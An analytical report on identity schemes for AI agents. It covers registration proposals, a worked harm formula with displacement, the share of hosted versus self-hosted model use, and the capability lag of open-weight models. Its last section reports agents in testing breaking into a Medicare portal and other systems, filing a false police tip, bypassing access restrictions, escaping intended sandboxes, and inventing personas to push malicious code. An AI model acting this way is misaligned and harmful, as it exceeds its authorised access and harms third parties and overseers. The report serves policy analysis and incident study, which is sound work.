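Supporters disagree about how much pressure to put on agents without an identity. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that market demand won't be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, a money launderer doesn't want to check, and many businesses would rather not know. They propose that the law eventually require agents to act in public only through registered companies with identifiable human owners, and require businesses to check the registration. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. They also outline a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

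*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) contains a similar proposal for firms whose agents deal with outside agents, and treats dealing with an unregistered agent as an avoidable risk where a registration system exists. The software that supervises the firm's connections can block any exchange with an outside agent that can't show it is registered.

Chan and colleagues are more cautious, recommending limited experiments, mainly where agents make financial transactions or contact people. They doubt that universal requirements are warranted and would rather slow agents without IDs than shut them out. They worry that governments will demand users' identities, and that agents with IDs will deal mostly with one another, leaving everyone else at a severe disadvantage. Nottingham reports a related concern among people working on web standards that sites might come to expect every bot to authenticate, which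 would make it harder for new operators to start.

This caution weakens their answer to the scam-call problem. Under the policy they recommend, an unidentified agent could still make some calls, which is less strict than requiring an ID for any telephone access. That policy could still greatly limit scams that depend on volume. If the telephone service allowed an unidentified agent ten calls a day, a scammer who needed 10,000 would have to pose as 1,000 separate callers. But the policy would do little against someone who needs only one successful call to a company's finance department.

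### What works from the first participant

The mechanisms need different amounts of adoption, and they need it from different parties.

| Mechanism | What the first participant gains | What needs wider adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrating scrutiny | A signed agent can get through more easily at any site that checks | Catching many more harmful bots, which requires most honest agents to sign |
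| Raising the cost of attempts | A service that requires an identity can protect itself | Keeping honest customers, whose agents must already have an accepted identity |
| Closing an agent channel | A service can pause the agents that use its own channel | Stopping a worm that also spreads outside the channel |
| Identification by the host | A provider can trace and suspend its own customers | Leaving attackers few capable hosts that won't identify them |
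| Following linked IDs | Police may find the company behind one sub-agent | Following the links across several companies, all of which must issue compatible IDs |

Hosts can therefore act without waiting for anybody else. The other mechanisms are harder to start, because agents have little reason to carry an identity until many services check for it, and services have little reason to check until many agents carry one. Rescorla and Barnes think a small site couldn't solve this by issuing credentials itself, because bots wouldn't authenticate there. A large company that sits in front of many sites might succeed.

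Chan and colleagues take some encouragement from HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. It became normal without central enforcement, partly because browser makers, search engine companies and other organisations pushed for it. A non-profit called Let's Encrypt also automated the issuing of the necessary certificates. They suggest a similar service for people who run their own agents, who might otherwise be unable to take part. Such a service would help honest operators join, which most of these mechanisms need. But if it issued identities to anyone at almost no cost, it would also bring *F* close to zero, and an attacker could replace a blocked identity as easily as an honest user could get a first one.

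## A calculation of when partial identification lowers total harm

Supporters of agent identification mostly describe the harm it could prevent, while sceptics mostly describe the harm it would not prevent. Both descriptions can be accurate, so whether total harm rises or falls depends on the amounts. The formula below puts both arguments in the same terms to show what would have to be true for each side to be right. It only tallies harm and does not come from either side's papers.

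### The formula

Divide the harm that agents cause in a year into three parts:

- *A* is harm from accidents and misbehaviour by agents whose operators comply with the scheme. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a company's agent that tries to stop customers from cancelling, discovers that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates to harassment.
- *H* is harm from malicious use of hosted agents, which a provider can suspend.
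- *S* is harm from malicious use of agents that are self-hosted or otherwise unidentified, for instance because the company hosting the model protects its customers.

Accidents involving honest operators who opted out fit none of these. The simplest treatment is to count them in *S*, since the scheme doesn't reach them either. Then:

**Net reduction in harm = a·A + h·H·(1 − d·e) + s·S − F**

The letters *a*, *h* and *s* stand for the fractions of *A*, *H* and *S* that identification prevents. *F* is new harm from misplaced trust in identified agents and from burdens on honest operators. (It is an amount of harm here, not the price of an identity.)

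The middle term allows for displacement, the movement of abuse to another target, tool, place or method after one route closes. Here *d* is the share of blocked abuse that moves, and *e* is how harmful that abuse is after moving, relative to before. Suppose providers suspend accounts that were causing 10 units of harm through fraud. If 60% of that fraud moves to self-hosted agents and is half as harmful there, it still causes 3 units of harm, so the suspensions prevent 7. Preventing an accident doesn't move it elsewhere, so *a*·*A* needs no such correction, and *s* already allows for any displacement within *S*.

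*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar sum to estimate how much cybercrime an AI model would add under different release conditions. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the yearly number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success, then adds up the results.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) recommends judging a technology by the risk it adds to what already exists, taking existing defences into account. By the same logic, *h* should exclude abuse that providers would have stopped even without the identity scheme.

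The calculation also compares harm in the same year with and without identification, not harm in one year with harm in the next. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while an index of AI use grew by about 350% a year. Over those two years, incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, but the number of incidents roughly quadrupled. The data are noisy, but an identity scheme introduced during such a period could have prevented many incidents and still appeared to fail because the total rose.

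### Two worked cases

The inputs in these two cases are invented to show how the calculation works. Each case starts with 100 units of harm.

| | Favourable case | Sceptical case |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of harm | *A* = 30, *H* = 30, *S* = 40 | *A* = 5, *H* = 15, *S* = 80 |
| Fractions prevented | *a* = 0.3, *h* = 0.4, *s* = 0.1 | *a* = 0.3, *h* = 0.4, *s* = 0 |
| Displacement | *d* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 | *d* = 0.9, *e* = 0.9 |
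| Accidents prevented, *a*·*A* | 9 | 1.5 |
| Hosted abuse prevented, after displacement | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | 6 × 0.19 = 1.14 |
| Other abuse prevented, *s*·*S* | 4 | 0 |
| New harm, *F* | 5 | 5 |
| Change in total harm | Falls by 16.4 | Rises by about 2.4 |

Identification is run equally well in the sceptical and favourable cases. It prevents the same fractions of *A* and *H* in both and creates the same amount of new harm. Total harm rises in the sceptical case because most of the harm comes from agents that the scheme doesn't affect, and because most of the hosted abuse that the scheme blocks comes back.

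### Which inputs matter most

One way to see what drives the difference is to give each case one input from the other and leave everything else alone.

| Input taken from the other case | Favourable case (starts at a reduction of 16.4) | Sceptical case (starts at an increase of 2.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of harm (*A*, *H* and *S* together) | Reduction of 8.7 | Reduction of 6.3 |
| Effect on unidentified attackers (*s*) | Reduction of 12.4 | Reduction of 5.6 |
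| Share of blocked abuse that moves (*d*) | Reduction of 14.6 | Increase of 0.7 |
| Harmfulness after moving (*e*) | Reduction of 13.5 | Increase of 0.2 |

In the favourable case, no single swap makes identification increase total harm. In the sceptical case, swapping either the sources of harm or *s* is enough to reduce total harm, but swapping *d* or *e* alone is not.

The more harm sceptics place in *S*, the more a small percentage cut in it lowers the total. With *S* at 80, identification would have to prevent only about 3% of that harm for the total to stop rising. Sceptics who put most harm outside the scheme's reach are therefore right only if *s* is almost exactly zero or *F* is larger than 5. Identification may not prevent even 3%, though, and *s* may well be zero if services treat unidentified agents like everyone else.

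Better detection by model providers would reduce harm much less in the sceptical case. Even if they blocked all hosted abuse (raising *h* from 0.4 to 1), total harm would still rise by about 0.65 units, because 81% of the blocked harm would return. In the favourable case, raising *h* only from 0.4 to 0.6 would prevent another 4.2 units of harm.

Every unit of new harm, *F*, cancels a unit of benefit, so total harm rises if *F* exceeds 21.4 units in the favourable case or 2.64 in the sceptical case. Estimating *F* also requires a value judgement, because it puts a customer's stolen money on the same scale as the trouble an honest person has when a service refuses their agent.

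In practice the inputs would change together. If telephone services required an identity from every automated caller, *s* would probably rise, but so would the burden on clinics that automate their appointment reminders. Suppose that in the sceptical case a strict requirement raised *s* from 0 to 0.05, preventing 4 units of harm. That requirement would be better than the original scheme if *F* grew by less than 4, and better than no scheme if *F* grew by less than about 1.6.

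### When displacement can cancel the benefit

Displacement alone can't raise total harm while *d*·*e* is below 1, because each unit of blocked abuse comes back as less than one unit. Total harm can then rise only if *F* exceeds the combined benefits. Someone who thinks a partial identified tier is harmful, and not just useless, therefore needs an argument about misplaced trust or burdens on honest operators, beyond the claim that attackers will go elsewhere.

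*F* doesn't have to be large in absolute terms, though. In the sceptical case, the benefits come to only 2.64 units, so 5 units of new harm are enough to raise total harm.

Criminologists apply the same reasoning to police operations. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* gives an example in which crime falls by 100 offences in the target area and rises by 50 in a comparison area, for a net reduction of 50. It calls displacement "benign" when the relocated crime does less harm than before and "malign" when it makes matters worse.

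*Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) uses the weighted displacement quotient, which Bowers and Johnson developed. The quotient is the change in crime in the surrounding area divided by the change in the target area, with both adjusted for the trend in a control area. When an operation has reduced crime in the target area, a quotient between 0 and −1 means that displacement has cancelled part of the benefit. At −1 displacement has cancelled all of the benefit, and below −1 the operation was worse than doing nothing. A quotient of −1 corresponds to *d*·*e* = 1, except that the quotient counts crimes while *e* also reflects how serious they are.

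The quotient can also be positive, which means crime fell in the surrounding area too. Ratcliffe and Breen found signs of this after a police operation in Camden, New Jersey. If blocking some agents discouraged abuse elsewhere, *d*·*e* would in effect be negative and the benefit would exceed *h*·*H*.

The product *d*·*e* can exceed 1 only if abuse becomes more harmful when it moves. With *d* at 0.6, *e* would have to be above about 1.67, and with *d* at 0.9, above about 1.11. This could happen, because someone who leaves a hosted service for a self-hosted model also escapes the service's monitoring and refusals. Anterola and colleagues assume that releasing a model's weights leads to twice as much AI-enabled harm as offering the same model through a public service. If *e* were 2, the reduction in the favourable case would shrink to 5.6, and the increase in the sceptical case would grow to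 8.3.

That factor of two is assumed, not measured. It also covers everyone who might misuse an open-weight model, whereas *e* covers only people a hosted service has blocked. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but highly motivated malicious actors are a concern. So *e* may well be below 1 for most blocked abusers and far above 1 for a few.

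### Average harm and worst-case harm

A single total hides the difference between a million small frauds and one disaster if they add up to the same amount. In an illustrative breakdown of cybercrime without AI, Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million phishing attempts a year. A tenth of these succeed, costing $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They also assume 12 attempts a year to compromise systems on a national scale. A tenth of these succeed too, costing $10 billion each, for a total of $12 billion. On these figures, a 15% cut in phishing would lower total harm as much as preventing every national-scale attack.

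Anterola and colleagues chose the figures to fit an overall estimate of $500 billion, so they aren't evidence of how real harm is distributed. But a scheme that mostly stops small frauds could greatly lower a total like this one without making the worst attacks less likely.

Two sources give reason to expect identification to have this uneven effect. Anterola and colleagues assume that restricting a model to vetted customers would leave 0.1% of the harm that low-skilled attackers could do with public access, but 9% of the harm that state-level attackers could do, because state-level attackers can pose as legitimate users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes expertise, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Rare catastrophic harms may therefore fall almost entirely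 within *S*, in the part that identification affects least.

Suppose 20 of the 40 units in *S* in the favourable case represent a disaster that would cause 20,000 units of harm and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. Identification could still reduce average harm by 16.4 units, entirely by reducing ordinary abuse and accidents. In a year without the disaster, harm would fall from 80 units to 63.6, about a fifth. In a year with it, harm would fall from 20,080 units to 20,063.6, less than a tenth of one percent.

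Identification could lower harm in almost every year and still raise the yearly average. If a few people blocked by hosted services moved to self-hosted models and raised the yearly chance of disaster from 1 in 1,000 to about 1.8 in 1,000, the increase would cancel the entire 16.4-unit reduction in harm. Nobody could detect a change that small from incident records. The average *e* in the formula would be about 2.8, even if nearly everyone who moved became less harmful.

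*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that when losses have a long tail, average performance doesn't summarise what matters. Trout and colleagues similarly worry, in the context of insuring agents, that the largest losses from single incidents are growing and that rare, severe events could come to dominate expected loss without much effort to control them.

Adding up fractions is also more accurate for some attackers than others. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) argues that someone who attacks large numbers of people has to make a profit on average, not just occasionally. Knowing a dog's name may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than it could earn. Defences that make each attempt slightly harder can therefore make such attacks unprofitable. Someone determined to reach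 one particular target needs only one way in, so closing nine routes out of ten may not stop them.

The three sources of harm aren't independent. Anterola and colleagues point out that stolen passwords can be used in ransomware attacks, although they count the two separately for simplicity. Blocking a hosted agent that steals passwords could likewise prevent a later attack by a self-hosted agent, but the formula leaves out that benefit unless *s* includes it.

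### The inputs in dispute

Most of the disagreement between supporters and sceptics comes down to different expectations about these inputs:

- **The split between *H* and *S*** depends on how much capable agent activity runs on hosted services. Sceptics put more of the harm in *S*.
- **The size of *A*** depends on how much harm comes from agents whose operators comply. Supporters expect accidents and hijacked agents to account for a substantial share.
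- ***d* and *e*** depend on whether blocked abusers stop or move elsewhere, and on what they can do once they have moved.
- ***s*** depends on which attackers an identity requirement deters, and on whether services can treat a missing identity as a useful warning.
- ***a* and *h*** depend partly on who joins. If the wrong operators choose to comply, a good record in the identified tier will be harder to achieve, and trust in it will be less deserved.
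- ***F*** depends on whether marks of verification lead people to trust agents too much, and on how heavily the scheme burdens honest operators.

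## How much capable agent activity runs on hosted services

The harm that model hosts could prevent by identifying and suspending agents depends on how many dangerous agents use hosted models. The calculation represents this as the split between *H* and *S*. If attackers can get equally good results from a model on their own hardware, a rule for hosts will mostly reach those who haven't yet switched.

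### What would have to be measured

The most direct measure would be the share of agents' actions, such as purchases, phone calls and page visits, that come from hosted models. But the shops and phone companies that handle them usually can't tell which model is behind an action, let alone whose hardware it runs on.

Hosts count tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, because they charge by the token, but token counts are a poor guide to how many actions agents take. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Kimi K3, an open-weight model built for long agent tasks, used about twelve times as many tokens per request as its predecessor.

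A third option is to weight activity by the capability it requires. Suppose a hosted model uses 1 million tokens to break into a company's network, while self-hosted models use 9 million to write spam. Hosted models account for 10% of the tokens but all of the activity that needed a highly capable model. This weighted share matters most for rare, serious harms. It is the hardest to calculate, because somebody would have to decide how many spam emails count as much as one intrusion.

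Nobody publishes any of these shares for agents as a whole. The total is unknown, mainly because only the operator keeps a record of what a self-hosted model does. Data on hosted use is also incomplete. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all existing measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen the largest cloud companies break down their usage by type of model.

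### Token shares of open-weight and closed models

The best public figures come from routing services, which let a developer send requests to many companies' models through one account. One of these, OpenRouter, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026, about 29 times as many as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th*. The nine most-used models included six Chinese models, which processed 111 trillion of those tokens, and three US models, which processed 19 trillion. Many Chinese models have open weights, though not all do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August had open weights, and that Chinese developers had built seven of those eight.

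Vercel runs a similar service, mainly for businesses, and estimates spending as well as tokens. The August figures come from *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), and the earlier ones come from Vercel.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | Under 4% |
| June | 29% | Under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |
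| August | 56% | 14% |

By October the token share had passed 70%, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

Spending is a crude way to weight usage by capability, since customers presumably pay more only when they think the more expensive model is better at the job. Closed models were still well ahead in spending in August, even though they processed fewer than half of the tokens. But open-weight models do get some of the demanding work. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of OpenRouter spending on writing code, and the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (Liu 2026, *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*).

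Large companies have been slower to adopt open-weight models but are also using them more. Databricks, a data company, tracks tokens on the models it hosts for enterprise customers. Blake (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*, reports that open-weight models' share of those tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November.

### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

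These figures cover only hosted use, because OpenRouter and Vercel forward requests to companies that run models, and Databricks counts only models on its own service. They are therefore not evidence that agents are moving beyond hosts' control.

Lambert reports that Fireworks, a company that serves open-weight models, said in November that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day for customers' customised models alone. That is more than the total for the routing service OpenRouter, whose 210 trillion tokens a week comes to 30 trillion a day.

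The same rule would not apply to every host. Vercel's open-weight figure for July counts only four Chinese labs that serve their own models (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai). A rule that bound every other host on Vercel's service would have covered about 64% of July's tokens and 91% of spending. To reach the rest, a regulator outside China would need those labs' cooperation or have to impose duties on the routing service. Existing oversight is narrower. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and reportedly leaves out open ones.

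Surveys don't separate hosted from self-hosted use either. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. A developer who rents Kimi from Fireworks and one who runs it on their own hardware would both count as using an open model. Among the developers surveyed, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge and 23% named the complexity of deployment, hosting or scaling, while only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Organisations that adopt open models get them into production 51% of the time, compared with 63% for closed models, according to Business Standard (2026).

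### The hardware a leading model needs

Almost no one can run a leading open-weight model at home. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, a technology investor. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, the parameters alone need 1.4 terabytes of memory. A top consumer graphics card has about 32 gigabytes, so storing them would take more than 40 cards.

Smaller models need much less hardware. Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top model of any kind on a general index of AI capability, and the best one that fits on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. A summary from August 2025 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the performance of frontier models, the best available at a given time, within a year or less of their release.

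An attacker can also rent a suitable machine from a cloud company. The cloud company has a customer and a payment record, but no model provider reads the requests. This is probably the most serious gap in a rule for model hosts, because the attacker needs skill and money but not a data centre.

Hosted models are cheap enough that few honest users would self-host a large model to save money. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates that 100 million tokens of simulated hacking cost about $1.19 on the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro at its developer's advertised prices. People who self-host are mostly paying for privacy or control. Attackers want both, so self-hosting probably accounts for a larger share of malicious activity than of agent activity in general, though how much larger is unknown.

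### How far open-weight models trail

An attacker who leaves hosted services gives up access to the best closed models. Several groups have measured this disadvantage as the lag between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on a general index of AI performance. The lag is the number of days between a publicly available closed model first scoring at least as high as an open-weight model and the open-weight model's parameters becoming public. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, and it stood at 93 days on 3 December.

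Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from January to late May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous, since the open-weight model only has to come out ahead in 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring a strictly higher score adds two months to the average.

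AISI tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated network attacks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and as well on the 32-step attack as closed models released just under seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
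|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, Amazon Ergo (the best US open-weight model) | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average since January | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

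The general estimates may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 tests and finds that open models lag by 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

None of these estimates include leading labs' unreleased models. This matters less here than in most debates about the lag, because an attacker with an ordinary account can't use those models.

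The lag shows no clear trend. AISI's estimate of the lag for hacking has narrowed, having been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's general average rose from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four in early 2026. About half a year seems a reasonable working figure for hacking, and somewhat less for general tasks.

### Whom providers have caught

The best-documented case of a serious attacker on a hosted model is an espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, spent about ten days working out its extent, and published its account that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

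Because Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, the company could see which organisations the agents were targeting and what work Claude was doing. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the hacking campaign, which it attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Hosting the model also let Anthropic cut off the attack by banning the accounts, but a small number of intrusions had already succeeded.

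These reports also describe ordinary criminals. In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then extort them. The company banned the accounts and shared technical details to help others spot similar attacks.

In November 2025, Google described malware that APT28, a Russian state-backed group, had used against Ukraine. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, through the AI platform Hugging Face, although APT28 could have run Qwen on its own hardware. Google thought the malware probably used stolen credentials, so the name on the account might have led investigators to the person they were stolen from rather than to APT28.

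In February 2026 Google examined Xanthorox, a tool that its sellers advertised to criminals as a private, self-hosted AI. Google found that it relied on several commercial AI products, including Google's own Gemini. Criminals who used it believing they had avoided hosted services were therefore using them indirectly. One case doesn't show that other such tools are similar, but it is a reason to be careful with criminals' claims about what they run.

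### What the threat reports can't show

Providers can report only abuse of their own services. Suppose 100 malicious groups use hosted models, and providers catch and report half of them. The reports would list the same 50 groups whether 10 or 1,000 other groups used self-hosted models, but the hosted share would be 91% in the first case and 9% in the second.

The reports may also give a misleading picture of hosted abuse. Providers are more likely to catch careless users than careful ones. They also choose which cases to publish, and they have more interest in showing that their monitoring works than in describing campaigns they missed.

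Investigators can partly avoid this problem by starting from the victims. Google learned from analysing malware that APT28 was using Qwen, even though another company was serving the model. Researchers could go further by applying Chocron and colleagues' tracing method to a sample of malicious agents and having all the major hosts search their logs. The share of agents that the hosts found would be a minimum estimate of the hosted share, since some hosts would miss a match or refuse to look. Such a study would be more useful to this debate than another year of threat reports, but no one appears to have published one.

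The threat reports so far indicate that *H* is well above zero, even for state-backed groups, and that it includes attackers who use open-weight models. They give no basis for a numerical estimate of *S*.

### How coverage decays

The sceptic can fairly reply that even if hosted models dominate today, an open-weight model will match today's best closed model within months, and nobody can recall it once it is released. AISI explains that a developer must control access to a model to monitor it and ban its users, and permanently loses that control once the parameters are public. A rule for hosts therefore covers a given level of capability only until open-weight models reach it.

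How quickly the coverage disappears depends on the lag, *L*, and on the share *m* of the remaining hosted attackers who move to self-hosting each month once they can. After *t* months, the share still on hosted models is:

**1 if *t* ≤ *L*, and (1 − *m*)^(*t* − *L*) after that**

Suppose a closed model becomes the first to carry out a type of attack on 1 January, and the lag is six months. Until 1 July, everyone who wants to use AI for this attack needs a hosted model. If a tenth of the remaining attackers then leave each month, 53% still use hosted models the following January and 15% a year after that. The table compares this case with a shorter lag and with faster departures. All the departure rates are invented.

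| Lag | Share leaving each month | Still hosted after 12 months | Still hosted after 24 months | Average over 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 10% | 53% | 15% | 57% |
| 3 months | 10% | 39% | 11% | 46% |
| 6 months | 50% | 2% | Almost none | 29% |

Halving the lag lowers average coverage by 11 percentage points, while the faster departures lower it by 28. The speed at which attackers take up self-hosting may therefore matter more than the lag, although debates about hosted coverage focus mostly on the lag because it is the part that anyone can measure. The APT28 case suggests that uptake can be slow, since the group was still using a host to run a model that anyone could download.

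Even after an attack that required a closed model in January becomes possible on self-hosted models in July, closed models may be able to do something else that open-weight models can't. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports that most traffic on Vercel's service runs on models less than two months old. That is shorter than most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models. If malicious users adopted the newest closed models as quickly, many of them would always be within a host's reach. But Vercel's customers are software teams, and much of their traffic goes to new open-weight models.

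Whether this renewal helps depends on the attack. Some harmful tasks need only a fixed level of skill, such as writing a convincing scam message in English, and open-weight models reached that level long ago. For these tasks, the remaining coverage comes from the convenience and price of hosted services. Open-weight models are becoming capable of some harder tasks too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

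In other attacks, the target's defenses improve too. A bank becomes harder to break into when it uses the latest models to find and fix its weaknesses, so an attacker whose model is always six months old has a lasting disadvantage.

Using data from METR, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag closed models by 4.4 months. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, and on these figures closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). Mozilla also estimates that open-weight models are improving faster, doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, the difference would vanish in about 11 months, but the other estimates show no clear trend, which is a reason to doubt that the rates will hold.

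AISI sees the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar capabilities without the same safeguards. This gives temporary coverage some lasting value. If a host catches an attacker using a new technique in March and warns the likely targets, they can fix the weakness before a self-hosted model can exploit it in September. The warning only helps targets that act on it in time. A bank probably would, but a small clinic with no security staff might still have the weakness years later.

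## Harm caused by agents whose operators comply

The lag between closed and open-weight models matters because some people want to use agents for harm, but several of the most serious agent incidents of 2026 involved no such people. They happened while OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI were testing models or using them internally, and none of these organizations wanted the damage. Operators like these would probably join an identity scheme, and OpenAI already signs its ChatGPT agent's requests. The harm their agents do belongs to *A* in the formula.

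### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, another government agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released in November.

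OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs." It emailed a Services Australia inbox for public tip-offs on 10 September, and staff there opened the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

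OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access, so the known direct harm was small. But the weakness that the agent found in June was still there in September, so others could have found it too.

If OpenAI had signed the agent's requests, the portal would still have accepted them. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), it offers statistics to anyone without requiring identification. The signature would have appeared in the portal's logs, but somebody would still have needed a reason to check them, and Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing before the email.

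When OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Services Australia would have had a reason to search its logs for OpenAI's signature and check what those agents had done. It might have found the breach seven weeks before OpenAI's email. Any other organisation could have run the same search. This would have been useful to other agencies, because *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may have compromised three other government systems.

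A signature wouldn't directly have shortened the four weeks between OpenAI documenting the breach and reporting it, since OpenAI already knew whose agent and whose portal were involved. It might have helped indirectly, because a company has less freedom to choose when to disclose an incident if the victim can find out on its own.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about a real unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

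Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police, who called the delay "unacceptable," then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

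Identification could have helped more here than in the Medicare case. The agent filled in an ordinary form, so if Anthropic had signed its test traffic, the signature would have arrived with the tip. A police site that checked signatures could have labelled the tip as coming from an AI agent, without anyone noticing something odd. It could also have refused all signed agents, though this would have turned away real witnesses who used an agent to fill in the form.

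Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes cases in which Claude ran commands on other people's servers or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token. Some incidents affected US federal, state or local agency websites. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

### Agents that were not supposed to be online

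Hugging Face is the only known victim in these cases that detected an attack before the operator did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI took a week to notice. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. In this case a signature could have saved days if the escaped agent's traffic had carried one.

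OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious incident, Claude broke into the same company in four runs, reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from one that belonged to a security company.

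Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and sent notices on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. Victims can use an agent's identity to contact its operator, but it doesn't give the operator a way to contact them.

Signatures would probably not have helped in those cases. Anthropic and the company that built the tests believed the agents had no internet access, so neither had a reason to make them sign requests to outside websites. Even a network set up to sign all outgoing traffic might miss requests that left through an unknown gap.

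AISI, by contrast, deliberately gave agents internet access when testing their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of AISI's 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations. Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again* describes the most serious case, in which an agent invented online personas to push malicious code into a real software project. Anderson adds that agents also used accounts other agents had created.

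AISI knew the agents were online, so it could have signed those requests. But the signature would have gone to the website hosting the project, and the person running the project would have seen only the invented persona unless the website had checked the signature and displayed the result. An agent that invents a persona might also send requests through an unsigned channel if it can find one, so the operator has to enforce signing from outside the agent.

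### Where the time went

| Incident | Time until the operator found it | Time from finding it to notifying the victim |
|---|---|---|
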